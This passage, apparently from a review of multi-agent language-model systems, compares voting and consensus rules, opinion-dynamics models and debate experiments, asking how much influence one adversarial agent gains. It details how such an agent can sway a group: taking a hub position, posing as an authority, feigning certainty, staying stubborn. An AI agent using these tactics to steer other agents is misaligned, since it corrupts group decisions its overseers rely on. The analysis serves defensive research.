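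Ranked voting can have the same problem. With four answers, a common version gives three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for fourth. Suppose three honest agents rank the right answer first and the same wrong answer second, and a fourth honest agent reverses those two. The right answer leads by 11 points to 9. If the adversarial agent then ranks the wrong answer first and the right answer last, the wrong answer wins by 12 to 11. The right answer would have won a simple majority vote by three to two.

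The outcome depends on how the ranks are scored. *RoundTable* (Cho, Shu et al., 2024) used a version of ranked voting that gives one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third, and so on. With this scoring, the right answer in the example would have stayed ahead by 3.75 points to 3.5, because first places count for more.

In sum, for a group of five:

| Rule | What one agent can force | What one agent can block |
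|---|---|---|
| Majority | Its choice, if the others split evenly between two answers | The other answer, in the same case |
| Unanimity | Nothing, unless a deadlock favours it | Any answer |
| Approval | Its choice, if the others approve everything | An answer that is tied or nearly tied |
| Ranked | Its choice, if the others also rank it high | A narrow favourite, by ranking it last |
| Cumulative | Its choice, if the others spread their points | A narrow favourite, by giving all points to a rival |

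### Comparisons with language models

Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven decision rules in groups of three Llama 3 agents, using six sets of questions and running each test three times. Four of the rules were votes held after three rounds of discussion. The other three were consensus rules, under which each agent says whether it agrees with the previous answer, and the discussion ends once enough agents do. The table gives the average score for each family of rules in the smaller (8B) and larger (70B) versions of the model. It leaves out approval voting because that rule so often failed to reach a decision.

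| Questions | 8B, voting | 8B, consensus | 70B, voting | 70B, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning in several steps) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

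Kaesberg and colleagues concluded from the small model's results that consensus is better for questions of knowledge, by 2.8 points on average, and voting is better for reasoning, by 13.2 points. The reasoning figure is less reliable because two thirds of it comes from the murder mysteries. Kaesberg, whose thesis describes the same experiments, warns that the small model had trouble following the instructions on that set, both alone and under the consensus rules. With the larger model, which didn't have this trouble, consensus did slightly better than voting on the murder mysteries, and voting overtook consensus on MMLU. The thesis also reports results on hard mathematics problems that contradict the pattern. The larger model scored 12.0% with voting and 23.2% with consensus, while a single agent reasoning step by step scored 26.7%.

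The reading questions are the only set with a large gap for both models, and they are the most informative about influence. Some have no answer in the passage, which the agents are supposed to notice. With the small model, voting did better on the questions that had an answer and consensus did better on those that didn't. Kaesberg explains that a misleading question would trick one agent into proposing a false answer, and the others would then vote for it. Under consensus, several agents in a row have to accept an answer, so one agent's mistake is less likely to become the final answer.

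Kaesberg and colleagues take this as a sign that consensus is less open to manipulation by a single agent. That is possible, but they did not test either kind of group with an adversarial agent. The consensus rules have a weak point, because the last agent writes the final answer from the latest messages. The voting groups also took an average of 3.38 rounds to decide, compared with 1.42 for the consensus groups, so the gap may partly reflect the length of the discussion.

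How the agents vote seems to matter less. Kaesberg varied what the agents knew when they voted, for example by showing them the whole discussion, giving them extra facts or confidence scores, or making the votes public instead of anonymous. These changes had little effect on accuracy. Public votes might matter more if one of the agents is adversarial.

Other experiments suggest that whether consensus or voting works better depends on the model. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of three agents on 264 questions about whether a statement followed from a given article of law. Consensus groups had to agree unanimously, or by two thirds if they reached the turn limit. Voting groups discussed for a fixed number of rounds and then ranked the answers. The table shows the groups' average accuracy over three years of questions, alongside each model's accuracy when it answered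 alone without special prompting.

| Model | Alone | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 68.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.6% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.9% | 84.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.2% | 85.2% | 88.6% |

Voting outperformed consensus with the two smaller models, but not with the two larger ones, where consensus did better. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that weaker agents give in too easily when they have to agree, so one mistaken agent can lead the whole group to a wrong answer, whereas stronger agents use the discussion to find errors. If that is right, a consensus rule gives a single agent more undeserved influence in groups of weaker agents than in groups of stronger ones.

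The results only partly fit this explanation. Qwen3 30B was no better than Qwen3 8B when each worked alone, yet each did better under a different rule. For Llama, nearly all the difference between the rules came from one of the three years. Llama and Qwen3 32B did best working alone. It is therefore safer to conclude that the better rule varies between models than that size or ability determines it.

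Cho and colleagues had three agents divide three goods among themselves, and each agent had a different favourite. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. The experimenters tested six voting rules and ran 100 negotiations under each. In each of a negotiation's ten rounds, the agents exchanged messages, made proposals and voted. If no proposal passed, the previous allocation stayed in force.

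After ten rounds, groups with a majority rule reached 79.6% of the greatest possible total benefit, compared with 48.5% for groups with a unanimity rule. Under unanimity, the allocation stayed the same in 93% of rounds. But unanimity was the fairest rule. The worst-off agent got 88% as much benefit as the best-off agent, compared with 64% under majority and 58% under plurality. One would expect this because unanimity gives each agent a veto, while under a majority rule two agents can pass a proposal that the third dislikes.

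The number of agents also affects how easily a minority can block a decision. A majority is three votes in groups of both four and five, so two agents can block a proposal in a group of four, but it takes three in a group of five. This is consistent with the results under the majority rule, where groups of four reached 65.0% of the possible benefit and groups of five reached 74.6%, although larger groups generally find it harder to agree.

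Cho and colleagues argue that a voting rule affects the outcome both through how votes are counted and through the agents' behavior, because agents that know the rule may change what they say and propose. Their experiment can't confirm this, since every agent knew the rule in every condition. Hiding the rule from the agents in half of the runs would separate the effect of knowing the rule from the effect of the counting.

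Most of these comparisons measured accuracy, which can hide differences in influence, and none changed one agent while holding everything else fixed. Cho and colleagues' fairness score comes closer to measuring influence, but it measures who benefited from the outcome, not who caused it.

### Evidence from human juries

For human voters, there is a well-known theory of how the rule might change behaviour. Suppose five jurors must all vote guilty to convict, guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and each juror has a piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. One juror's evidence points to innocence. That juror's vote affects the verdict only if the other four vote guilty, and if they vote according to their evidence, all four must have seen signs of guilt. The odds of guilt in that case are:

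(0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁴ × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 12.7 to 1

The defendant is then about 93% likely to be guilty, despite the juror's own evidence. A juror who reasons this way has grounds to vote guilty, and so do the others. Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* explains how the theorists Feddersen and Pesendorfer concluded from this that a unanimity rule can make a jury more likely than a majority rule would both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty, and that a bigger jury can make wrongful convictions even more likely. Here the veto gives a lone dissenter a reason not to vote according to their own information, which the veto is supposed to protect.

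In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory on groups of three and six people, under majority and unanimity rules, with and without deliberation before the vote. As the theory predicts, many participants under unanimity voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. But juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority, which is what people usually expect and the opposite of what the theory predicts. The researchers could explain both results with a model in which voters think strategically but sometimes make mistakes.

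Free discussion seems to make the voting rule matter less. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity. Without discussion, the rules led to clearly different outcomes. When participants could talk before voting, they generally shared what they knew, the differences between the rules shrank and the groups made better decisions. The AI agents in the comparisons above also talked before they decided, which may partly explain why many of the gaps between rules are only a few points. For the same reason, those experiments can't show how well a rule limits the effect of one agent's ballot when the agents have not already influenced one another.

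## What changes when agents talk before they decide?

If agents talk before they vote, an adversarial agent can change the others' votes as well as cast its own. Take again a group of five in which four agents are honest and each is right with probability 0.7. Without discussion, the group is right 65.2% of the time. Now suppose that discussion gives the adversarial agent a one in five chance of persuading each honest agent that had the right answer to switch. Each honest agent is then right with probability 0.56, and the group's accuracy falls to 40.7%. Persuasion lowers the group's accuracy by about 24 points in this example, more than the 18.5 points it lost when the adversarial agent replaced an honest voter.

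This example leaves out how the honest agents influence one another. They may correct each other's mistakes, but an agent that has accepted a false claim may pass it on. Working out the total effect requires a model of how opinions spread through a group.

### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the simplest such model in 1974. Each agent's opinion is a number, such as the probability it gives to a certain answer. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it can see:

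x_i(t+1) = sum over j of w_ij × x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is agent i's opinion in round t, and w_ij is the weight agent i gives to agent j's opinion. An agent can also give weight to its own opinion. The weights are never negative and stay the same in every round, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

If every agent can affect every other, directly or through others, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion, all opinions approach a single value. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, give that value as a weighted average of the starting opinions:

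final opinion = sum over j of π_j × x_j(0), where π_j = sum over i of π_i × w_ij

The number π_j is agent j's share of the outcome. It depends on how much weight other agents give to agent j and on how large those agents' shares are. If every agent in a group of five gives a third of its weight to agent A and a sixth to each of the other four, A's share is a third. But an agent with only one reader can also have a large share if everyone else listens to that reader.

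The weights also determine how fast the group agrees. Disagreement halves about every ln 2 ÷ (−ln |λ|) rounds, where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. |λ| lies between 0 and 1 and is generally smaller in groups with more connections, so those groups usually agree faster. When |λ| is 0.8, disagreement halves about every three rounds.

### Stubborn agents

In DeGroot's model, agents forget where they started, while in the Friedkin–Johnsen model they keep some weight on their starting views. Abedini and colleagues write the second model in a form that separates this stubbornness from an agent's attachment to its latest opinion:

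b_i(t+1) = γ_i × s_i + (1 − γ_i) × [α_i × b_i(t) + (1 − α_i) × sum over j of w_ij × b_j(t)]

- b_i(t) is agent i's opinion in round t.
- s_i is its starting view.
- γ_i is its stubbornness, the weight it keeps on that starting view in every round.
- α_i is its resistance, the part of the remaining weight that it gives to its own latest opinion.
- w_ij is the weight it gives to agent j among the agents it listens to.

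If every γ_i is 0, this is DeGroot's model again.

Resistance on its own only delays an agent's shift toward another agent's position, while stubbornness limits how far it shifts. Suppose an honest agent starts at 0 and hears only an adversarial agent that stays at 1. With a resistance of 0.9 and no stubbornness, the honest agent covers a tenth of the remaining distance in each round and still converges to 1. With a stubbornness of 0.2 and no resistance, it moves to 0.8 at once and stays there.

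Abedini and colleagues combine the two into one number, which measures an agent's susceptibility to others:

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) ÷ (1 − (1 − γ)α)

This is how far the honest agent in the example eventually moves. It is 0.8 for an agent with a stubbornness of 0.2 and no resistance. For an agent without stubbornness, it is always 1 unless the agent ignores everyone.

That is why a single wholly stubborn agent can convert an entire group that has no stubbornness. Suppose the adversarial agent's opinion stays at 1. The honest agent with the lowest final opinion holds an average of the opinions it listens to. None of those is lower than its own, so they must all equal it. The same is true of the opinions those agents listen to, and so on. In a connected group, this chain eventually reaches the adversarial agent, so the lowest final opinion must also be 1.

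The adversarial agent can convert the others without being competent or having a good reputation. If they give it little weight, the conversion only takes longer. Suppose that in a group of five, the four honest agents start at 0, the right answer, while the adversarial agent stays at 1, the wrong one. If each honest agent divides its attention equally among the other four agents, the honest agents' opinions reach 0.25 after one round, 0.44 after two, 0.58 after three and 0.94 after ten. If each agent then votes for the closer answer, the group chooses the right answer by four to one after two rounds, but the wrong answer unanimously after three. The stopping rule can therefore determine whether a stubborn agent gets its way.

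### Three positions for an adversarial agent

When the honest agents are somewhat stubborn, their final views fall between their starting views and the adversarial agent's. Abedini and colleagues calculated how much of the group's final average comes from one wholly stubborn agent. N is the number of agents, ψ is each honest agent's susceptibility, and w is the weight an honest agent gives the adversarial one when hearing several agents.

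The first formula is for an adversarial agent at the hub of a star, where the others hear only the hub:

share = 1/N + (N − 1)ψ ÷ N

In a fully connected group, where everyone hears everyone, it is:

share = 1/N + w(N − 1)ψ ÷ [N(1 − ψ(1 − w))]

At the edge of a star, where only an honest hub hears the adversarial agent directly, it is:

share = 1/N + wψ(1 + (N − 2)ψ) ÷ [N(1 − ψ²(1 − w))]

The 1/N term appears because the adversarial agent's own opinion counts towards the average even if it influences no other agent. The rest comes from the honest agents whose opinions it has changed.

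For a group of five with a susceptibility of 0.8 and equal attention, w is a quarter. If the honest agents start at 0 and the adversarial agent stays at 1, the results are:

| Position of the adversarial agent | Final opinions of the honest agents | Its share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.80 each | 84% |
| Fully connected group | 0.50 each | 60% |
| Edge of a star | 0.38 for the hub, 0.31 for the other three | 46% |
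| Nobody listens | 0 each | 20% |

A vote would exaggerate the differences between the positions. The adversarial agent would win five to zero from the hub and lose four to one from the edge, while the honest agents in the fully connected group would be exactly undecided.

The formulas also show how much attention an adversarial agent needs to get a share of more than half. With five agents and a susceptibility of 0.8, it needs 15% of each honest agent's attention in the fully connected group, or 31% of the hub's attention when it is at the edge. At the hub, it faces no competition for attention, and a susceptibility of just over 0.375 is enough.

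Adding honest agents helps only if they take attention away from the adversarial one. The table keeps susceptibility at 0.8 and compares equal attention with a case in which the adversarial agent always gets a quarter of the attention:

| Group size | Hub | Fully connected, equal attention | Edge, equal attention | Fully connected, fixed 25% | Edge, fixed 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 60% | 46% | 60% | 46% |
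| 21 | 81% | 21% | 13% | 52% | 34% |
| 101 | 80% | 5% | 3% | 50% | 32% |
| No limit | 80% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 31% |

When agents pay equal attention to one another, each new honest agent reduces the weight that the others give to the adversarial agent. If the adversarial agent instead holds a fixed share of attention, the newcomers divide up the rest, and each is as exposed to it as the first four were. An agent might keep a fixed share by writing more persuasively than the others or by posing as an authority. One possible defence is to give less weight to agents that have answered test questions badly.

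Even equal attention protects a large group less than the percentages make it seem, because the adversarial agent's influence shrinks more slowly than an equal share does as the group grows. Its influence is three times an equal share in the fully connected group of five and almost five times an equal share in the group of 101, where it still has about five times the influence of each honest agent.

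### Do language models average?

Abedini and colleagues tested the Friedkin–Johnsen model on groups of four to eight agents, one of them adversarial. The agents ran on six language models from 2025 and 2026, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. They discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and stated in each round how probable they thought each option was. The researchers then fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen equation, which the agents did not know, to these probabilities.

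The equation fit the data closely, with an R² of 0.851 to 0.982 across models and question sets (1 is a perfect match). When the researchers fitted it only to the rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three, R² ranged from 0.766 to 0.968. Ministral 3 14B, the smallest of the six models, had the loosest fit. The three positions also ranked in the predicted order, with the hub the most dangerous. But predicting the last three rounds is easier than it sounds, because opinions in these groups usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, and a forecast of no change after round seven might have done well too.

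DeGroot's simpler model did much worse in experiments by Yazici and colleagues. They gave 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model, starting positions for, against or neutral on topics such as Bitcoin and veganism. The agents talked for 80 rounds, and another language model scored their opinions. The groups usually came close to agreement, but DeGroot's model predicted the final position correctly only 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When the only options were "for" and "against", it was right 60% of the time.

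The agents seemed to have views of their own that outlasted their assigned starting views. Groups that began with a large majority against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that began in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, groups tended to drift in favour instead. The speed of agreement still matched the theory closely. The connections between agents helped determine how fast a group agreed, but were little help in predicting what it would agree on.

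These results are compatible with those of Abedini and colleagues. In their version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an agent's starting view can include a leaning from the agent's training, which influences the agent in every round. DeGroot's model has no such influence. The tasks also differed, since one study used a determined adversary and questions with a correct answer, and the other used matters of opinion.

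A more direct test is to show a model its own earlier estimate and one from a peer, then record its new estimate. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* reports more than 70,000 such exchanges with eight small open models. If the models had averaged, every new estimate would have been between the two old ones. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% were outside that range. Some of these came from a drift that also occurs without a peer, but in clear disagreements, 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the peer's estimate, which no average with positive weights can produce.

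Wording also affected the outcome in simulations based on the measured responses of Qwen2.5 3B. With the same connections and starting opinions, the final average opinion was 0.30 when messages were assertive and 0.61 when they were hedged. All eight language models had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. The Friedkin–Johnsen model still has good support as a rough description of a debate with a stubborn adversary, but it is less reliable for predicting where a group without one will end up.

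Linear averaging leaves out the quality of the arguments, which is its most important omission. The weight w_ij depends only on who is speaking to whom, so it is the same for a valid proof as for a bluff. If agents treated messages this way, talk would spread right and wrong answers equally well.

### Does debate make the agents more accurate?

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves a theorem about such agents. In its model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. In each round, the agent gives one answer at random, with probabilities equal to its beliefs. Then, for each agent it hears, including itself, it adds one to the tally for the answer that agent gave.

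The theorem covers any agent whose belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it listens to. This is true, for example, of identical agents that all hear one another. The agent's expected belief after the next round is then the same as its belief now:

expected p(t) = p(t − 1)

A run of debate can raise or lower an agent's belief, but on average the gains and losses cancel out. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale.

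Suppose five identical agents each start with a tally of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five answers in the first round are right. When each agent adds the five answers to its tally, the right answer has 9 out of 15, which is again 0.6. If four answers are right, each agent's belief in the right answer rises to 10 out of 15, or 0.67. If only two are right, it falls to 8 out of 15, or 0.53.

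The theorem is about the average agent, so the group's vote can still get worse. In this example, the vote is right 68.3% of the time before debate and 67.5% after one round, although each agent is as accurate as before. The agents have all heard the same five answers, so an unlucky first round misleads all of them together.

A debate that is neutral on average can also give a single agent a lot of influence. If one of the five agents changes its first answer from wrong to right, everyone's belief in the right answer rises by 6.7 percentage points, and the answers in later rounds build on that change.

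This neutrality disappears when one agent is adversarial. If the fifth agent always gives the wrong answer, the four honest agents' expected belief in the right answer drops from 0.6 to 0.56 after one round, 0.53 after two, 0.51 after three and 0.49 after four. Their belief keeps falling towards zero, but more and more slowly, because each round adds less to what the agents have already heard. The adversary therefore takes over as the stubborn agent did, but more slowly.

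Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven sets of questions, with five copies of one model in each group. The table shows the average accuracy for two small models from 2024. In these debates, every agent read all the others' answers, and a vote after the last round decided the outcome.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
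| Two rounds of debate, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Choi and colleagues also report that the individual agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, as the theorem predicts. Results were similar for the larger Qwen2.5 32B on two of the question sets, where voting and the best debates scored within a percentage point of each other.

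One set of simple arithmetic questions accounts for much of the gap in the table. On that set, Qwen2.5 7B scored 99% with a vote, 81% alone and 67% after five rounds of debate. Without it, two rounds of debate and a plain vote were about equal for Qwen (73.4% and 73.2%), though voting still led by 2.5 points for Llama. Debate probably did real damage on arithmetic, because a process that is neutral on average would not easily explain a group scoring well below its average member.

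The experiments support the claim that debate among copies of a small model adds little to a vote. They are weaker evidence about groups whose members have different information, because copies of one model have little new information to give one another. When Choi and colleagues gave the copies different professional roles, the results again depended on the subject. Two rounds of debate scored about 2 points higher than a vote on medical questions and 13 points lower on school mathematics.

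Debate can improve on its starting point if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. In the example with five identical agents, suppose each right answer adds 1.2 to the tally and each wrong answer still adds 1. Expected belief then rises from 0.6 to 0.614 in one round. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by making agents keep a right answer once they had given it. Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9% after five rounds, but the method requires someone who already knows the right answers. Two substitutes that favoured the majority's answer were more accurate than ordinary debate, but both reached only 76.3% after two rounds, slightly less than a plain vote.

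Later papers look for more practical ways to give right answers an advantage. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected belief in the right answer rises if agents give more weight to confident messages and confidence is at least slightly related to being right. An adversarial agent can break that condition by claiming to be certain. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), each agent also adjusts its belief according to its own private critique of the arguments. Belief in the right answer then rises if training has made these critiques favour the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) recommends debating only when this is likely to correct mistakes, which requires at least one agent to start with the right answer.

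All of these proposals depend on agents being able to recognise a good argument. If they can, discussion gives more influence to agents that deserve it, but otherwise it mostly rewards agents that speak confidently or refuse to change their position.

### Arguments compared with plain averaging

Another way to find out what arguments contribute is to replace them with arithmetic. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) did this for a simulated medical clinic. Three agents running on Qwen3.5 4B, a small model, represented patient intake, the doctor and the scheduler. On a scale from 1 to 9, each agent rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime.

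The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds. In one version they saw only one another's ratings, and in another they also exchanged reasons and objections. In a third, a formula replaced the agents and moved each rating 35% of the way towards the group's average in every round.

Before the exchange, each agent gave more relative weight to its own role's concern than the other two did. The intake agent cared most about waiting, for example. This was true in all 12 combinations of three agents and four descriptions of the clinic's situation. The table shows what was left of these differences after three rounds:

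| Method | Difference remained | Unclear | Difference reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of scores | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Exchange of scores and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Averaging by formula | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The formula was bound to preserve the agents' order, because it moves every score the same fraction of the way towards the average. Talk changed the order surprisingly often. This matters because an agent that represents patients adds little to a group if it ends up giving waiting less weight than the other agents do.

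Talking also made the agents less responsive to the facts. When Boresta and colleagues raised the waiting time in the clinic's description, the agents' rating for waiting rose by an average of 0.59 points before any exchange, 0.29 after they had exchanged scores, and 0.19 after they had exchanged arguments. Averaging by formula, by contrast, leaves the group's mean response unchanged. The response to overtime also shrank by about half or more in both versions, but it shrank less with arguments than with scores alone.

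This loss did not bring the agents closer to agreement. When the description showed high overtime, their weights were about twice as far apart after talking as before. A possible explanation is that the agents paid more attention to one another than to the clinic. In the second and third rounds, 96% of valid contributions referred to another agent's argument, but only 9% of those made when waiting times were high mentioned waiting time.

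The ratings had no correct values, so the experiment can't show that the averaged ratings were better. A more capable model might also have kept to its role. But the results show that exchanging arguments can remove distinctive views that a simple average would have kept, and such views are often the reason for having several agents.

### Influence without arguments

Some agents gain influence even when there is nothing to argue about. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, had 24 agents choose among three meaningless five-letter labels, with no correct answer. In each step, the program picked a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker read its memory of the last 20 labels it had heard, then said one label without giving reasons. The listener added that label to its own memory.

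Each group contained eight copies each of a strong, a medium and a weak model from the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each agent started with a memory full of its model's label. The strongest model's label took over the group most often in all seven families, whereas all three labels would have had an equal chance if agents had repeated labels in proportion to their memory. When only two models competed, the larger one won 67% to 83% of the time, depending on the family. Models of similar size from different families won at rates closer to chance.

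Minegishi and colleagues explain this by what they call assertion strength, the tendency to say the most common label in memory more often than its share of the memory would suggest. An agent with this tendency keeps repeating its label after it begins to hear others, while weaker models respond less consistently and drift towards that label. In the Gemma 4 family, the estimated strengths were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52 from the largest to the smallest model, and the largest model's label won 78% of the runs. The researchers estimated these strengths from the same runs, so the match between strength and winning is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

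On questions that have an answer, a stronger model's greater influence is often justified because it is more likely to be right. Here the stronger model had no better information or reasoning, so its extra influence was unjustified, even though every agent was honest. The same could happen when agents settle on a file format or a naming convention. However, the experiment measured the combined influence of eight copies, and a single strong agent among many weaker ones might have much less.

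## How much harm can one dishonest agent do in a debate?

In a synchronous debate that ends with a vote, an adversarial agent can't persuade the others until they have read its first answer. Comparing the majority's answer before and after the exchange therefore shows how much harm the agent does through persuasion, beyond the harm done by its own vote.

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of debate with an adversary in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*. Three agents running on the same model answered multiple-choice questions over three rounds, and one of them had instructions to argue for a wrong answer. These groups were typically 10 to almost 40 percentage points less accurate than all-honest groups. The table shows how much the majority's accuracy changed between the first and last rounds, in percentage points.

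| Model | Common misconceptions | General knowledge | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −29.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | −25.4 | −23.2 | −14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | −23.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 |
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +8.8 |

Persuasion did a lot of damage in every group except those running on GPT-4o, the strongest of the five models. In the GPT-4o groups, the honest agents agreed with the adversarial one less often at the end of the debate than at the start. Warning the honest agents about a possible adversary helped with most models.

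*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara et al., 2026, *Scientific Reports*) reported a similar loss of 10% to 40%. Agreement on wrong answers rose by more than 30%, and neither simple warnings nor more agents or rounds reliably prevented the harm.

### What an honest peer would have added

An adversarial agent also takes a place that a useful agent could have filled. To measure this loss, Nilayam and colleagues started with three copies of Llama-3.1-70B and replaced one with gpt-oss-120b, a model from a different family. The new agent was honest in one group and adversarial in the other. Each group debated 262 hard mathematics problems three times, with five rounds per debate. The table shows results for the honest Llama agents.

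| Measure | Three Llama agents | Two Llama agents and an honest peer | Two Llama agents and an adversarial peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed after the first exchange | 12.3% | 42.2% | 44.2% |
| Share of those changes that were harmful | 89.1% | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| Changes to a right answer, out of all answers | 1.3% | 27.3% | 4.4% |
| Changes to a wrong answer, out of all answers | 11.0% | 14.8% | 39.8% |
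| Accuracy before debate | 44.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Accuracy after debate | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |

(The all-Llama group's revision rate is lower here than the 21.8% reported earlier because the two analyses used different selections of answers.)

The honest peer made the Llama agents change their answers more than three times as often, and most of the additional changes were corrections. The adversarial peer prompted about as many changes, but nine in ten of those ended in a wrong answer. If the adversarial peer always votes for a wrong answer, the right answer wins a majority only if both Llama agents vote for it, so the group's accuracy can't exceed about 22%.

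Replacing the honest peer with an adversarial one lowered the Llama agents' final accuracy by 49.3 points. Of this drop, 29.3 points were the lost benefit of having the honest peer, and the other 20 were a fall below the accuracy that three Llama agents reached without any outsider. The honest peer's benefit was so large because it could solve many problems that the Llama agents couldn't, and they rarely corrected one another.

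Nilayam and colleagues ran the same comparison with GPT-4.1 and with very small models. The GPT-4.1 groups also worked on hard mathematics with gpt-oss-120b as the new peer. The small-model groups worked on school mathematics, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model joining 1-billion-parameter Llama models. The last two columns break down the accuracy lost when the new peer is adversarial instead of honest.

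| Original model | Three copies | With honest peer | With adversarial peer | Forfeited benefit | Further damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% | 29.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% | 3.6 | 6.9 |

With GPT-4.1, the harmful-revision rate fell from 73.6% to 58.8% with an honest peer and was 75.7% with an adversarial one. The effects on accuracy were also smaller, and nearly all of the loss came from missing the benefit of an honest peer. For the smallest models, most of the loss was direct harm from the adversarial peer, because an honest peer helped them little.

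These figures bear on whether to add an outside agent whose honesty is uncertain. Adding it raises expected performance if the probability that it is adversarial is below:

break-even probability = benefit of an honest peer ÷ (benefit of an honest peer + damage from an adversarial one)

Nilayam and colleagues put harmful-revision rates into this formula and got break-even probabilities of 98.4% for Llama-3.1-70B, 87.6% for GPT-4.1 and 76.5% for the smallest models. By that measure, an outside agent is worth adding even if it is probably hostile. But the harmful-revision rate in the Llama-3.1-70B group was already so close to its ceiling that an adversarial peer could barely raise it. Using final accuracy instead gives 59%, 96% and 34%. The 96% is uncertain because it depends on a difference of only 0.3 points between the all-GPT-4.1 group and the group with an adversarial peer. All these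 probabilities should be lower wherever losing a right answer is worse than missing a correction.

### Adding an honest peer to a compromised group

An honest peer from another model family may also help a group that already has an adversarial member. Nilayam and colleagues tested this by taking groups of two honest copies and one adversarial copy of the same model and replacing one honest copy with an honest gpt-oss-120b. The table gives the flip rate, the share of questions that all honest agents got right at first but at least one of them got wrong in the end.

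| Original model and questions | All copies honest | One copy adversarial | One copy adversarial, one honest outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, university science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

A likely explanation is that copies of one model tend to have the same weaknesses. When an honest agent doubts a right answer, its copy may well doubt it too, and the adversarial agent then offers the only confident argument. An agent running a different model is more likely to know the answer and can give reasons for it.

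Experiments with scripted peers support this. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone and then again after reading the peers' answers. When all four peers gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it on 22.8% of the general-knowledge questions they had initially answered correctly. When one peer gave the right answer and the rest were wrong, this fell to 15.3%. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the difference to what the dissenter said rather than to the break in unanimity.

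The flip rates in the table probably overstate how much the outsider protects the others. After the replacement, gpt-oss-120b is one of the two honest agents that the flip rate covers, and it may be harder to mislead. The earlier comparison is better evidence that an outsider helps its peers, because its accuracy figures covered only the Llama agents.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the outsider's different training and how much from its greater ability, because Nilayam and colleagues only tested outsiders that were better at mathematics than the agents they joined.

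Other experiments suggest that diversity alone isn't enough. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed groups of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters only occasionally beat the best group of identical agents. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested ten agents on difficult knowledge questions, half running on Llama-3.1-8B and half on Ministral-3-8B. Despite the mix of models, accuracy fell by 14.0 points in debate. It also fell by 10.8 points when the agents revised their answers without talking, so most of the loss might have happened without peer influence.

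### Honest but weaker agents

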